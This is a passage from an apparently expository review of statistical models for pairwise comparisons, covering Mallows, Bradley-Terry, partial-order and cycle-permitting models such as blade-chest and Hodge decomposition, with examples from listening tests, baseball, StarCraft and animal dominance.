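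The test suited the Mallows model in two ways. Answers derived from a ranking contain no cycles, so the researchers could correctly use the version that assumes perfect consistency, while the hierarchical model allowed for contradictions that never occurred. The participants also agreed strongly because they were all judging the same physical weights, and strong agreement makes it easier to fill in one person's ranking from the others. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who contradict themselves or have unusual tastes.

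Three of the five researchers, Crispino, Vitelli and Frigessi, had developed the Mallows approach. Crispino and Frigessi also produced the other report that the hierarchical model does poorly with sparse data, in unpublished work. Liu and colleagues state that comparing precision properly would need a systematic study. Li and colleagues, a different team, found that Plackett-Luce did better than Mallows on the sound data, but both scored worse than coin tosses.

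In a ranking, misplacing one item can displace another. For example, participants overestimated the weight of potato Q. When Liu and colleagues fitted models to the complete rankings, the Mallows model with footrule or Kendall distance put Q fifth with high certainty, which forced the next potato, G, into sixth place. The Plackett-Luce model was less certain about both positions, because a high score for one item does not take a place away from another.

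### What scores can do that rankings cannot

Scores also show how much better one item is than another. If an assessor chooses A over B in six of ten comparisons and A over C in nine of ten, the Bradley-Terry model estimates odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for A over C. Under a constant mistake rate of 10%, the first set of answers multiplies the odds that A ranks above B by 81, and the second multiplies the odds that A ranks above C by about 43 million. Both orders would be practically certain under the Mallows model, although this assessor hardly distinguishes A from B. Repetition also makes Ford's condition easier to satisfy, since an item that usually wins will occasionally lose. Crispino and colleagues therefore discuss the hierarchical model as a method for repeated comparisons.

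Features of the items and the assessors are easy to include as well. In the sound experiment, for example, an analyst could write each score as

u_i = β₁ × (pitch varies) + β₂ × (volume varies) + β₃ × (flatness of movement),

and estimate three coefficients instead of twelve scores. Letting β₂ depend on musical experience would test directly whether trained listeners care more about volume. Crispino and colleagues instead estimated the rankings first and compared them with the questionnaires afterwards. Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser introduced assessors' characteristics into Bradley-Terry models in 1998. In 2010, Francis, Dittrich and Hatzinger added random effects for differences that those characteristics do not explain, but they applied the method to answers derived from complete rankings, which cannot contain cycles.

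Even the developers of the Mallows approach see advantages in continuous scores. Vitelli and colleagues write that these scores give the Plackett-Luce model much flexibility, and Liu and colleagues note that they make computation easier.

### Two diseases, five events

Scores can also be more stable when there are very few rankings. In *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)*, Hao and Austerweil (2025) wanted to predict the order in which signs of illness appear in patients who have several brain diseases at once. They had a known order for each disease and needed to combine two to four of these orders into one.

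In preliminary experiments, they ran each method repeatedly on the same orders and measured agreement between runs with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all runs give the same order and close to 0 if the results are unrelated. W was about 0.1 for the Mallows model's central ranking and above 0.9 for Bradley-Terry. They therefore took the central ranking from a Bradley-Terry fit, built a Mallows distribution around it and set the precision by hand.

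Results can be stable between runs without being accurate, as one of their own illustrations shows. In the first disease, amyloid changes come first, followed in order by tau changes, cognitive decline and shrinkage of the hippocampus. In the second, white matter lesions come first, then shrinkage of the hippocampus, then cognitive decline. Six orders of the five events conflict with these sequences on only one pair, so a Mallows sampler could easily settle on different ones in different runs. The Bradley-Terry model uses no better information. Nothing precedes amyloid changes or white matter lesions, so neither has a finite score. Their estimated order can therefore depend on where the algorithm stops, and it will look stable if the algorithm always stops in the same place.

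The experiments involved no assessors or pairwise answers, but they suggest that for small groups, a single ranking taken from a Mallows analysis may be one of many that fit almost equally well. Users should therefore look at the whole posterior distribution and compare several runs.

### Several rankings in one person

A person may also have no single order to recover. Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from pairwise comparisons*, assume that a population shares a few Mallows distributions, each with its own central ranking and spread. Each assessor j has a set of weights w_jc, which say how often each distribution c guides their choices. For every question, the model draws a distribution according to the weights, draws a complete ranking from it, and reports the item that this ranking puts higher. The probability of choosing item i over item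 k is therefore

p_j(i, k) = Σ w_jc × P_c(i ranks above k),

where the sum runs over the shared distributions. In the clustering model for the sound experiment, by contrast, each listener belongs to one cluster and keeps one ranking throughout.

The adviser who always picks the nearer meeting place fits this description, with three orders each weighted one-third. If each question comes on a random teaching day, she produces the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%, and the reverse cycle with probability 1/27, or about 4%. A Bradley-Terry model would have to make the two cycles equally likely.

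That 30% is also the highest probability the model allows for any particular cycle, because its choice probabilities come from a mixture of orders and so satisfy the triangle inequality. The model still can't plausibly explain the student who repeated one cycle in eight consecutive sessions, since the chance of 64 such cycles in a row is at most about 1 in 10³⁴.

Ding and colleagues estimate the shared distributions with a method for finding topics in text, treating assessors as documents and their answers as words. Their accuracy guarantees require many assessors but only a few answers from each. They also require that, for each distribution, some pair of items appears in an order that almost never occurs in any other distribution. Ding and colleagues prove that this last condition nearly always holds when there are many more items than distributions.

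Crispino and colleagues consider the assumption hard to justify with only twelve sounds, and their results support this. In the three consensus rankings from the sound experiment, the best pair for identifying cluster 2 is S3 over S7, but cluster 1's consensus ranking places S7 only four places above S3. Since rankings in cluster 1 vary widely, many of its members would also put S3 above S7. The method is also limited to the Kendall distance and describes a person by weights instead of one ranking.

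### Leaving some pairs unranked

Li and colleagues give each item K numbers to build the partial orders that they fitted to the clusters of listeners. One item ranks above another only if all K of its numbers are larger. This gives an ordinary ranking when K = 1. A larger K can leave some pairs unranked, but the order never contains a cycle.

The employer's three applicants each have two numbers, one for intelligence and one for experience. In each pair, one applicant is more intelligent and the other more experienced, so the partial order leaves all three pairs unranked.

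In the basic model, an assessor always picks the higher item of a ranked pair and tosses a coin for an unranked one. Three unranked items therefore produce a cycle 25% of the time, even if the assessor makes no mistakes. A noise term also lets the assessor ignore the partial order with probability p. In the version that Li and colleagues prefer, the choice then depends on the items' average numbers, so the chance of contradicting a ranked pair is less than p/2 and falls as the averages move apart. They estimated p at about 18% for the listeners, so the chance of such a contradiction is below 9%.

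The employer gives the same three answers every time, so a coin toss describes the choices poorly. Leaving the applicants unranked is correct, but the model does not capture the rule the employer uses to choose between them.

The hierarchy works like that of the personal scores. A parameter τ controls how closely each assessor's numbers follow the shared ones, from unrelated partial orders at τ = 0 to identical ones at τ = 1. However, pairwise answers contain little information about so flexible a structure. In simulations with ten items and five assessors, who each gave 5 to 20 lists, Li and colleagues checked how many of the estimated order relations were real:

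| Items in each list | Estimated relations that were real | Real relations found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 68% |
| 5 | 65% | 67% |
| 10 | 81% | 81% |

Part of the improvement comes from having more data, since a list of ten items orders 45 pairs at once. But with two items per list, as in a pairwise experiment, about two-thirds of the estimated relations were false. In the sound data, several clusters had many top sounds that were not ranked against each other and a few sounds that were clearly worse, which suggests that a strict ranking from 1 to 12 overstates how finely these listeners could distinguish the sounds.

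Li and colleagues' other preference data set, which is harder to interpret, comes from Ghana, where 111 people each tasted and ranked three of 13 sweet potato varieties. The clustered partial-order model again had the best predictive score, but its partial orders were almost complete rankings. Li and colleagues call it surprising that such a complex model predicted best. Because the model left so few pairs unranked, allowing unranked pairs can hardly explain its advantage, which may come from the clustering or the noise term.

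### Assumptions, data and results

The choice between these models depends largely on how many questions each person answers and whether the analyst needs a ranking for each person.

| Model | What it assumes about a person | Source of cycles | Data it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows with mistakes | One fixed ranking and the same mistake rate for every pair | Mistakes | A few answers each, without repeats, from a group that broadly agrees or forms clusters | Probabilities for the consensus and individual rankings, but not the strength of preferences |
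| Hierarchical Bradley-Terry | A fixed score for each item | Random choices between items with close scores | Many or repeated comparisons per person; otherwise the prior matters greatly | Shared and personal scores, and rankings from sorting them |
| Thurstone with random effects | Lasting tastes plus a new error in each comparison | The new errors | In Böckenholt's studies, repeated comparisons covering all items | Shared scores, the spread of tastes and personal rankings |
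| Mixed-membership Mallows | Several orders, with a new ranking drawn for each answer | Answers that come from different rankings | Many people with a few answers each, and a distinctive pair for each order | The shared orders and each person's weights, but no single personal ranking |
| Hierarchical partial orders | An order that may leave pairs unranked | Coin tosses on unranked pairs, and noise | Long lists, or pairwise answers pooled within clusters | Partial orders for the group and for each person or cluster |

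## 2016 to 2026: models that treat cycles as real

Another family of models drops the assumption of a ranking and lets the choice probabilities themselves form a cycle. These models can represent the choices of the employer with the threshold rule, which neither mistakes nor coin tosses explain. Most of this work concerns sport, games and animals, where the same pairs of players, teams or birds meet repeatedly.

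### What rock-paper-scissors requires

Bradley-Terry log-odds are differences between scores, so they cancel around any cycle:

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0.

Rock-paper-scissors needs all three log-odds to be positive, so no set of scores can produce it. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives the three players with fixed throws either even odds or a false ranking.

A model can represent cycles by adding a separate number for each pair of items, since these numbers need not sum to zero around a cycle. Twelve items would need 66 numbers. With few comparisons per pair, most of them would reflect chance, so each of the models below restricts them in some way.

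### Blades and chests

Chen and Joachims published the blade-chest model in 2016. It gives each item i a score r_i and two points in a space with d dimensions, its blade b_i and its chest c_i. In one version, the log-odds of item i beating item j are

|b_j − c_i|² − |b_i − c_j|² + r_i − r_j,

where |x − y| is the distance between two points. Item i has an advantage if its blade is close to j's chest while j's blade is far from its own.

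Two dimensions are enough to represent rock-paper-scissors. Spearing and colleagues place rock's blade at scissors' chest, scissors' blade at paper's chest, and paper's blade at rock's chest. Suppose the three chests form a triangle with sides of length 2. Rock's blade is then at distance 0 from scissors' chest, and scissors' blade is at distance 2 from rock's chest. If the scores are equal, the log-odds of rock beating scissors are 2² − 0² = 4, which is a probability of 98%. Scissors beats paper and paper beats rock with the same probability.

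With 15 teams and two dimensions, the model has 56 free parameters for 105 pairs. Spearing and colleagues object that this is too many when the cycles are simple and too few when each pair departs from the overall ranking in its own way. Lee and Chen (2025) add in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* that the fitting procedure is not guaranteed to find the best solution, because the function it maximises can have several peaks.

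In 2019, Makhijani and Ugander proposed a simpler model in which each item has several skills, and the item that wins on most of them wins the comparison. The gambles with three coloured marbles have this structure, with each colour corresponding to a skill.

### A few levels of special advantage

Spearing and colleagues start from the full set of pair-specific numbers and make many of them equal. The log-odds of item i beating item k are

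r_i − r_k + θ_ik, with θ_ki = −θ_ik.

A positive θ_ik means i does better against k than their scores predict. The model allows only K different nonzero sizes of advantage. With K = 1, for example, every θ is 0, c or −c, where c is a single positive number. The scores also take a limited number of values, so two items can tie.

Spearing and colleagues infer the number of levels rather than having the analyst choose it. They give K a prior with mean 2 and the number of unknown score levels a prior with mean 7. Their reversible jump MCMC sampler can split a level in two, merge two levels or move a pair from one level to another. The posterior distribution therefore includes the uncertainty about how many levels there are.

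The scores and the θ values are not separately identifiable without a further restriction, because raising an item's score has the same effect as raising its θ against every opponent. Spearing and colleagues set the score of one reference item to zero, along with θ for all its pairs. This restriction makes the raw estimates hard to interpret. In rock-paper-scissors with rock as the reference and log-odds of 4 for the winner of each match, paper has a score of 4, scissors has a score of −4, and θ for paper against scissors is −12. The researchers therefore report how far the fitted log-odds differ from those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. In a balanced tournament, this difference is 4 for each winner, which matches the game's symmetry.

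Scores alone no longer determine a ranking. Spearing and colleagues prefer to rank items by their average probability of beating the others, which ties rock, paper and scissors at 50%.

### Nine seasons of baseball

They tested the model on American League baseball from 2010 to 2018. Each season had 14 or 15 teams. Teams in the same division met about 20 times, and other pairs five to seven times. For each season, the researchers fitted the models to a random 70% of the games, predicted the other 30%, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

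They measured accuracy by log-loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual result). Giving each side a 50% chance scores 0.693. The next table shows the average improvement on that score over the nine seasons, and the typical probability (geometric mean) given to the actual result, calculated from each improvement.

| Model | Average improvement | Range across seasons | Typical probability of the actual result |
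|---|---|---|---|
| Spearing and colleagues | 0.047 | 0.034–0.073 | 52.4% |
| Majority of skills | 0.022 | 0.009–0.051 | 51.1% |
| Blade-chest | 0.021 | 0.009–0.048 | 51.1% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.017 | 0.005–0.046 | 50.9% |

The new model did best in every season, and its total improvement was 2.8 times that of Bradley-Terry. The gain is small in absolute terms because single baseball games are hard to predict, but it is evidence that some pairings had lasting peculiarities. A model that had fitted only chance results would have predicted the hidden games worse.

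The 2018 results reduced the probability of the Bradley-Terry model, which has no special advantages, from a prior of 14% to a posterior of practically zero, and they favoured advantages of a single size. Baltimore won 11 of its 19 games against Tampa Bay, a much stronger team. The new model put Baltimore's log-odds in this pairing 0.78 above the Bradley-Terry value, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.22. Because the two teams met often, Tampa Bay's losses to Baltimore had counted heavily against it in the Bradley-Terry ranking. The new model moved Tampa Bay from sixth to fifth.

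Spearing and colleagues left home advantage out of their model, although it could look like a special advantage over an opponent if one team hosted most of the games in a pairing. They consider this a minor problem because no team hosted more than 70% of the games in any pairing in 2010 and 2011, or more than 57% in later years.

### Limiting the complexity of the whole table

Lee and Chen wanted a method for thousands of players, most of whom never meet, unlike baseball, which has few teams and many games. They arrange the log-odds for all pairs in an n × n table, with one row and one column for each player. They assume the table has approximately low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns explain most of it, as when a handful of skills or strategies decide most matches.

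The method finds the log-odds that make the results most probable, subject to a limit on the table's nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, each of which measures the strength of one pattern, so the limit restricts both the number of patterns and their strength. The analyst chooses the limit by testing several values on results held back from the fit. Unlike the blade-chest problem, this one has no local peaks lower than the highest one, so a computer can find the best solution.

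Lee and Chen prove that, with high probability, the average squared error of the estimated choice probabilities is at most

constant × C × √(1/(p × n)).

Here C × n is the limit on the nuclear norm, and p reflects how likely any two players are to meet. The product p × n is proportional to the number of matches per player, so quadrupling the matches per player halves the bound. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Because the constant is unspecified, an analyst cannot use the theorem to work out how large the error is in a particular data set.

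The method beat the Bradley-Terry model throughout their simulations, which used 500 to 2,000 players. The simulated log-odds came from random low-rank tables with no built-in order of strength, so Bradley-Terry had little to find. Two sets of real results are more informative:

| Data | Players | Pairs that had met | Correct predictions, low-rank | Correct predictions, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
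| StarCraft II, a strategy video game | 1,958 | 1.9% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Men's professional tennis | 723 | 6.4% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

StarCraft II players choose between military units that are strong against some opponents and weak against others, much as in rock-paper-scissors. Lee and Chen suggest that professional tennis allows fewer such matchups, because opponents soon exploit any one-sided player.

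They also report that 70% of all groups of three StarCraft players violate strong stochastic transitivity, which a group can do without forming a cycle. If the log-odds of the three pairs were random and unrelated, 75% of groups would violate it. Most pairs of players had never met, so the 5-point gain in correct predictions is better evidence of intransitivity than the 70% figure.

The limit on the nuclear norm restricts complexity in general and does not favour rankings over cycles. A table for rock-paper-scissors has rank 2, the same as a Bradley-Terry table. This may be one reason the method performs slightly worse than Bradley-Terry when a ranking describes the data well.

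### Splitting log-odds into scores and cycles

Okahara and colleagues restrict only the cycles. They use combinatorial Hodge theory, which splits any set of flows on a network into separate kinds. If every pair of items has log-odds, those log-odds divide in exactly one way into a part that comes from scores and a purely cyclic part.

Suppose the log-odds are 1.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C, and 1 for C over A. If these log-odds came from scores alone, they would add up to zero. They add up to 3, so the cyclic part is 3/3 = 1 on each edge of the triangle. Subtracting 1 from each log-odds value leaves the differences between the scores.

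| Comparison | Probability | Log-odds | Cyclic part | Difference between scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 82% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 62% | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C over A | 73% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores are 1/6 for A, −1/3 for B and 1/6 for C. Each is the sum of the item's log-odds against the others, divided by the number of items. For A, this is (1.5 − 1)/3.

B usually beats C, but C has the higher score because it often beats A, while B usually loses badly to A. A score in this model therefore summarises how an item does against all the others, and it can give the wrong prediction for a particular pair.

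The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up. The squared log-odds sum to 1.5² + 0.5² + 1² = 3.5. The cyclic part contributes 3 of this and the scores contribute 0.5, so 86% of the total is cyclic.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same probabilities, with every pair compared equally often, does not recover these scores. It puts C 0.03 above A and A 0.38 above B, so with enough data it would rank C alone in first place. Okahara and colleagues warn that when the data are wins and losses, even a balanced experiment does not make the Bradley-Terry scores equal to the score part of the log-odds. They object to Spearing and colleagues' approach because it measures cycles as departures from this distorted fit. But C also has the highest average probability of winning, 55.4% against 54.3% for A, so whether A and C should tie depends on whether the analyst wants to average log-odds or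 probabilities.

With more than three items, each trio can have its own circulation. The log-odds of item i beating item j are

M_ij = s_i − s_j + Σ Φ_ijk,

where Φ_ijk is the strength of the circulation from i to j to k and back, and the sum runs over every third item k. Several sets of Φ values produce the same log-odds, so the model estimates only the combinations that make a difference. For n items, there are n − 1 free numbers for the scores and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 for the cycles. Twelve items need 11 and 55.

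The 2026 version of the model adds covariates, which are measured features of the pairs. A feature of individual items, such as the volume of a sound, enters the model as the difference between the two items' values. These differences cancel around a cycle, so they can explain only the scores. A feature of the pair itself, such as whether two animals are mates, can explain cycles as well. The model's remaining scores and cycles describe what the covariates don't explain.

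### A prior that expects few cycles

Without a restriction, the 55 cyclic numbers would fit chance variation. Okahara and colleagues give them a horseshoe prior, under which each number z_l is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ × λ_l. A small τ can shrink all the cyclic numbers toward zero, while a large λ_l can let an individual z_l stay far from it.

Both factors follow a half-Cauchy distribution, which has a median of 1 and a long tail. Each λ has a 6% chance of being below 0.1 and a 6% chance of being above 10. Small cyclic effects therefore shrink almost to zero, while strongly supported ones stay nearly intact. If all the cyclic effects shrink to zero, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. The scores have a normal prior.

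### The probability that a ranking exists

Sampling from the posterior distribution gives many tables of log-odds. A table satisfies weak stochastic transitivity if the favourites in all pairs fit one order, possibly with ties. The share of tables that satisfy this condition estimates the posterior probability that a coherent ranking exists. Like a Bayes factor, this probability can favour either the existence or the absence of such a ranking.

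This condition becomes harder to meet as the number of items grows, since a single cycle among three nearly equal items violates it. To measure how large the cycles are, an analyst therefore needs the cyclic share of the log-odds rather than the probability.

When no coherent ranking exists, Okahara and colleagues offer two summaries. Take four items with these posterior probabilities:

| Claim | Probability |
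|---|---|
| A usually beats D | 97% |
| B usually beats D | 97% |
| C usually beats D | 97% |
| A usually beats B | 95% |
| C usually beats A | 90% |
| B usually beats C | 75% |

If the last three claims are independent, A, B and C form a cycle in this direction with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 64%.

One summary is a ranking of blocks of items. Every item in a higher block must credibly beat every item in a lower one, and the method makes as many blocks as this rule permits. Here the result is {A, B, C} above {D}, with no order given within the first block.

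The other is a dominance graph, which draws an arrow for each credible preference and may contain cycles. The analyst sets a limit on the Bayesian false discovery rate, which is the expected share of arrows that are false, and then adds arrows, most probable first, as long as their average probability of error stays within the limit. In this example, the first five arrows have an average error probability of 4.8%, and all six have 8.2%. With a limit of 5%, the graph therefore leaves out "B beats C" and shows no cycle, while with a limit of 10% it shows the whole cycle. The probability of a cycle is 64% whichever limit the analyst chooses, so a graph without a cycle does not mean that a ranking probably exists.

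The same limit applies to the blocks. The three claims about D that follow from them each have a 3% chance of being wrong, so they satisfy either limit. Blocks are useful for deciding things like which items to drop, but the graph is more useful when nearly all the items fall into one block.

### Simulations with ten and thirty items

In an earlier version of the paper, which did not include covariates, the researchers compared their model with a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model and the model of Spearing and colleagues. They simulated 100 comparisons of every pair among ten items and checked how often a 95% interval contained the true log-odds, which should happen 95% of the time.

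| Model | Coverage, data with cycles | Coverage, data without cycles | Computing time, data with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 16% | 94% | 2.0 seconds |
| Spearing and colleagues | 75% | 80% | 1,592 seconds |
| Okahara and colleagues | 94% | 97% | 1.3 seconds |

The Bradley-Terry intervals are almost useless when cycles exist. Okahara and colleagues generated the data from their own model, which gives that model an advantage over the others. The running times also partly reflect differences between the programs.

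A later test with 30 items and three covariates was harder because the model had to estimate a cyclic part with 406 dimensions. Coverage for the scores stayed at about 95%, but coverage for the cyclic part fell to 87%, and to 80% when the log-odds were half as large. The version without covariates had wider intervals and covered the cyclic part better, at 92% and 87% respectively. With many items, a 95% interval for a cyclic effect may therefore contain the true value less than 95% of the time. The running time rose to about 90 seconds, because the time needed to estimate the cyclic part grows quickly with the number of items.

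Another test hid some of the 190 pairs of 20 items. The model could still predict the score difference for a hidden pair, because each item's score also depends on its other comparisons. It could not predict the cyclic part this way. Estimates of that part came mostly from the prior, and comparing more of the other pairs barely improved them. Similarly, in the model of Spearing and colleagues, the data provide no information about the special advantage in a pairing that never took place.

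### Canaries, guanacos and baseball again

Okahara and colleagues applied the model to records of dominance between animals. They used two covariates for a group of canaries, one for sex and one for whether two birds were mates, and none for a group of guanacos, which are relatives of the llama.

| Result | Canaries | Guanacos |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared log-odds from scores | 57% | 95% |
| Share from cycles | 43% | 5% |
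| Probability that a coherent ranking exists | 0% | 63% |

The canaries had no overall pecking order, at least in the pooled records. The covariates explained 82% of the score part but only 34% of the cyclic part. Okahara and colleagues interpret the effect of sex on the scores as male dominance. The 34% must come from the mate covariate, since the sexes of the birds can affect only the scores.

The guanacos appear to form a hierarchy with slight irregularities, but the data are insufficient to determine whether these break the order. The probability that their choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which any Bradley-Terry model requires, was 4%.

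The researchers tried nine versions of the horseshoe prior, with stronger or weaker shrinkage, to see how much the results depended on it. The canary results hardly changed. For the guanacos, the probability of a coherent ranking varied between 56% and 68%, and one pair of animals with nearly even odds swapped places.

The earlier version of the paper also analysed Major League Baseball from 2020 to 2025. It attributed 61% of the squared log-odds of 30 teams to cycles, with a 95% interval from 48% to 73%. Okahara and colleagues call this strong evidence that baseball is far from transitive. But the cyclic part has 406 dimensions and the scores have 29, so random log-odds would be about 93% cyclic. Some of the 61% may therefore be uncertainty spread over many dimensions. Only 55 of the 4,060 groups of three teams had a cyclic effect whose 95% interval excluded zero. The successful predictions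 by Spearing and colleagues are better evidence that baseball has real cycles.

The paper describes the Los Angeles Dodgers as a moderately strong team with extra advantages over most opponents. In this model, a team's cyclic effects add up to zero across its opponents, so the Dodgers' advantages must be balanced by equally large total disadvantages against the other teams, including Houston, Pittsburgh, Boston and Kansas City. Cyclic effects can therefore explain which teams the Dodgers beat, but not their high average log-odds.

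### Group cycles without cyclic people

These models usually pool all comparisons of a pair, regardless of who made them, and return one set of log-odds for the group with no individual rankings. Pooling loses little when the items are baseball teams, because the game decides the result and there are no assessors. But the cyclic part becomes ambiguous when people compare sounds or job applicants.

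In a large group divided like Condorcet's three voters, the log-odds would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on each edge. The scores would all be zero and the model would classify the pattern as 100% cyclic, even though everyone's preferences were transitive. Okahara and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work has explained intransitivity as a mixture of transitive orders, but their covariates describe pairs of items, not the people who compare them.

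Pooling can also hide real cycles. If half of a group always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half always has the reverse preferences, every pair splits evenly. The estimated cyclic part is then zero, although everyone's preferences are intransitive.

The same problem arises when data cover a long period. If the strongest of three teams changes from season to season, the combined results can form a cycle even if each season had a clear order. Okahara and colleagues combined six seasons in their baseball analysis, while Spearing and colleagues treated each season separately in their main analysis. Lee and Chen leave changes over time and differences between raters to future work.

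Analysts could avoid pooling people by fitting a separate model to each person, but each person would have to answer the same questions many times. Tversky's first student answered each pair of gambles 20 times. When the log-odds that the weighing model gives for this student are split into scores and a cyclic part, all five gambles score within 0.06 of zero and the pattern is 99.7% cyclic. Collecting 20 answers per pair for twelve sounds would take 1,320 answers from each listener, instead of the 30 that each one gave.

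Even then, a cyclic part would not prove that one person has cyclic preferences. The adviser who picks the nearer meeting place has log-odds of 0.69 on each edge, just like the divided group, because her ranking changes with the day. To distinguish her from someone who is intransitive on every occasion, the analyst must know which answers she gave on the same day. All the models in this family use only the win counts for each pair, which omit that information.
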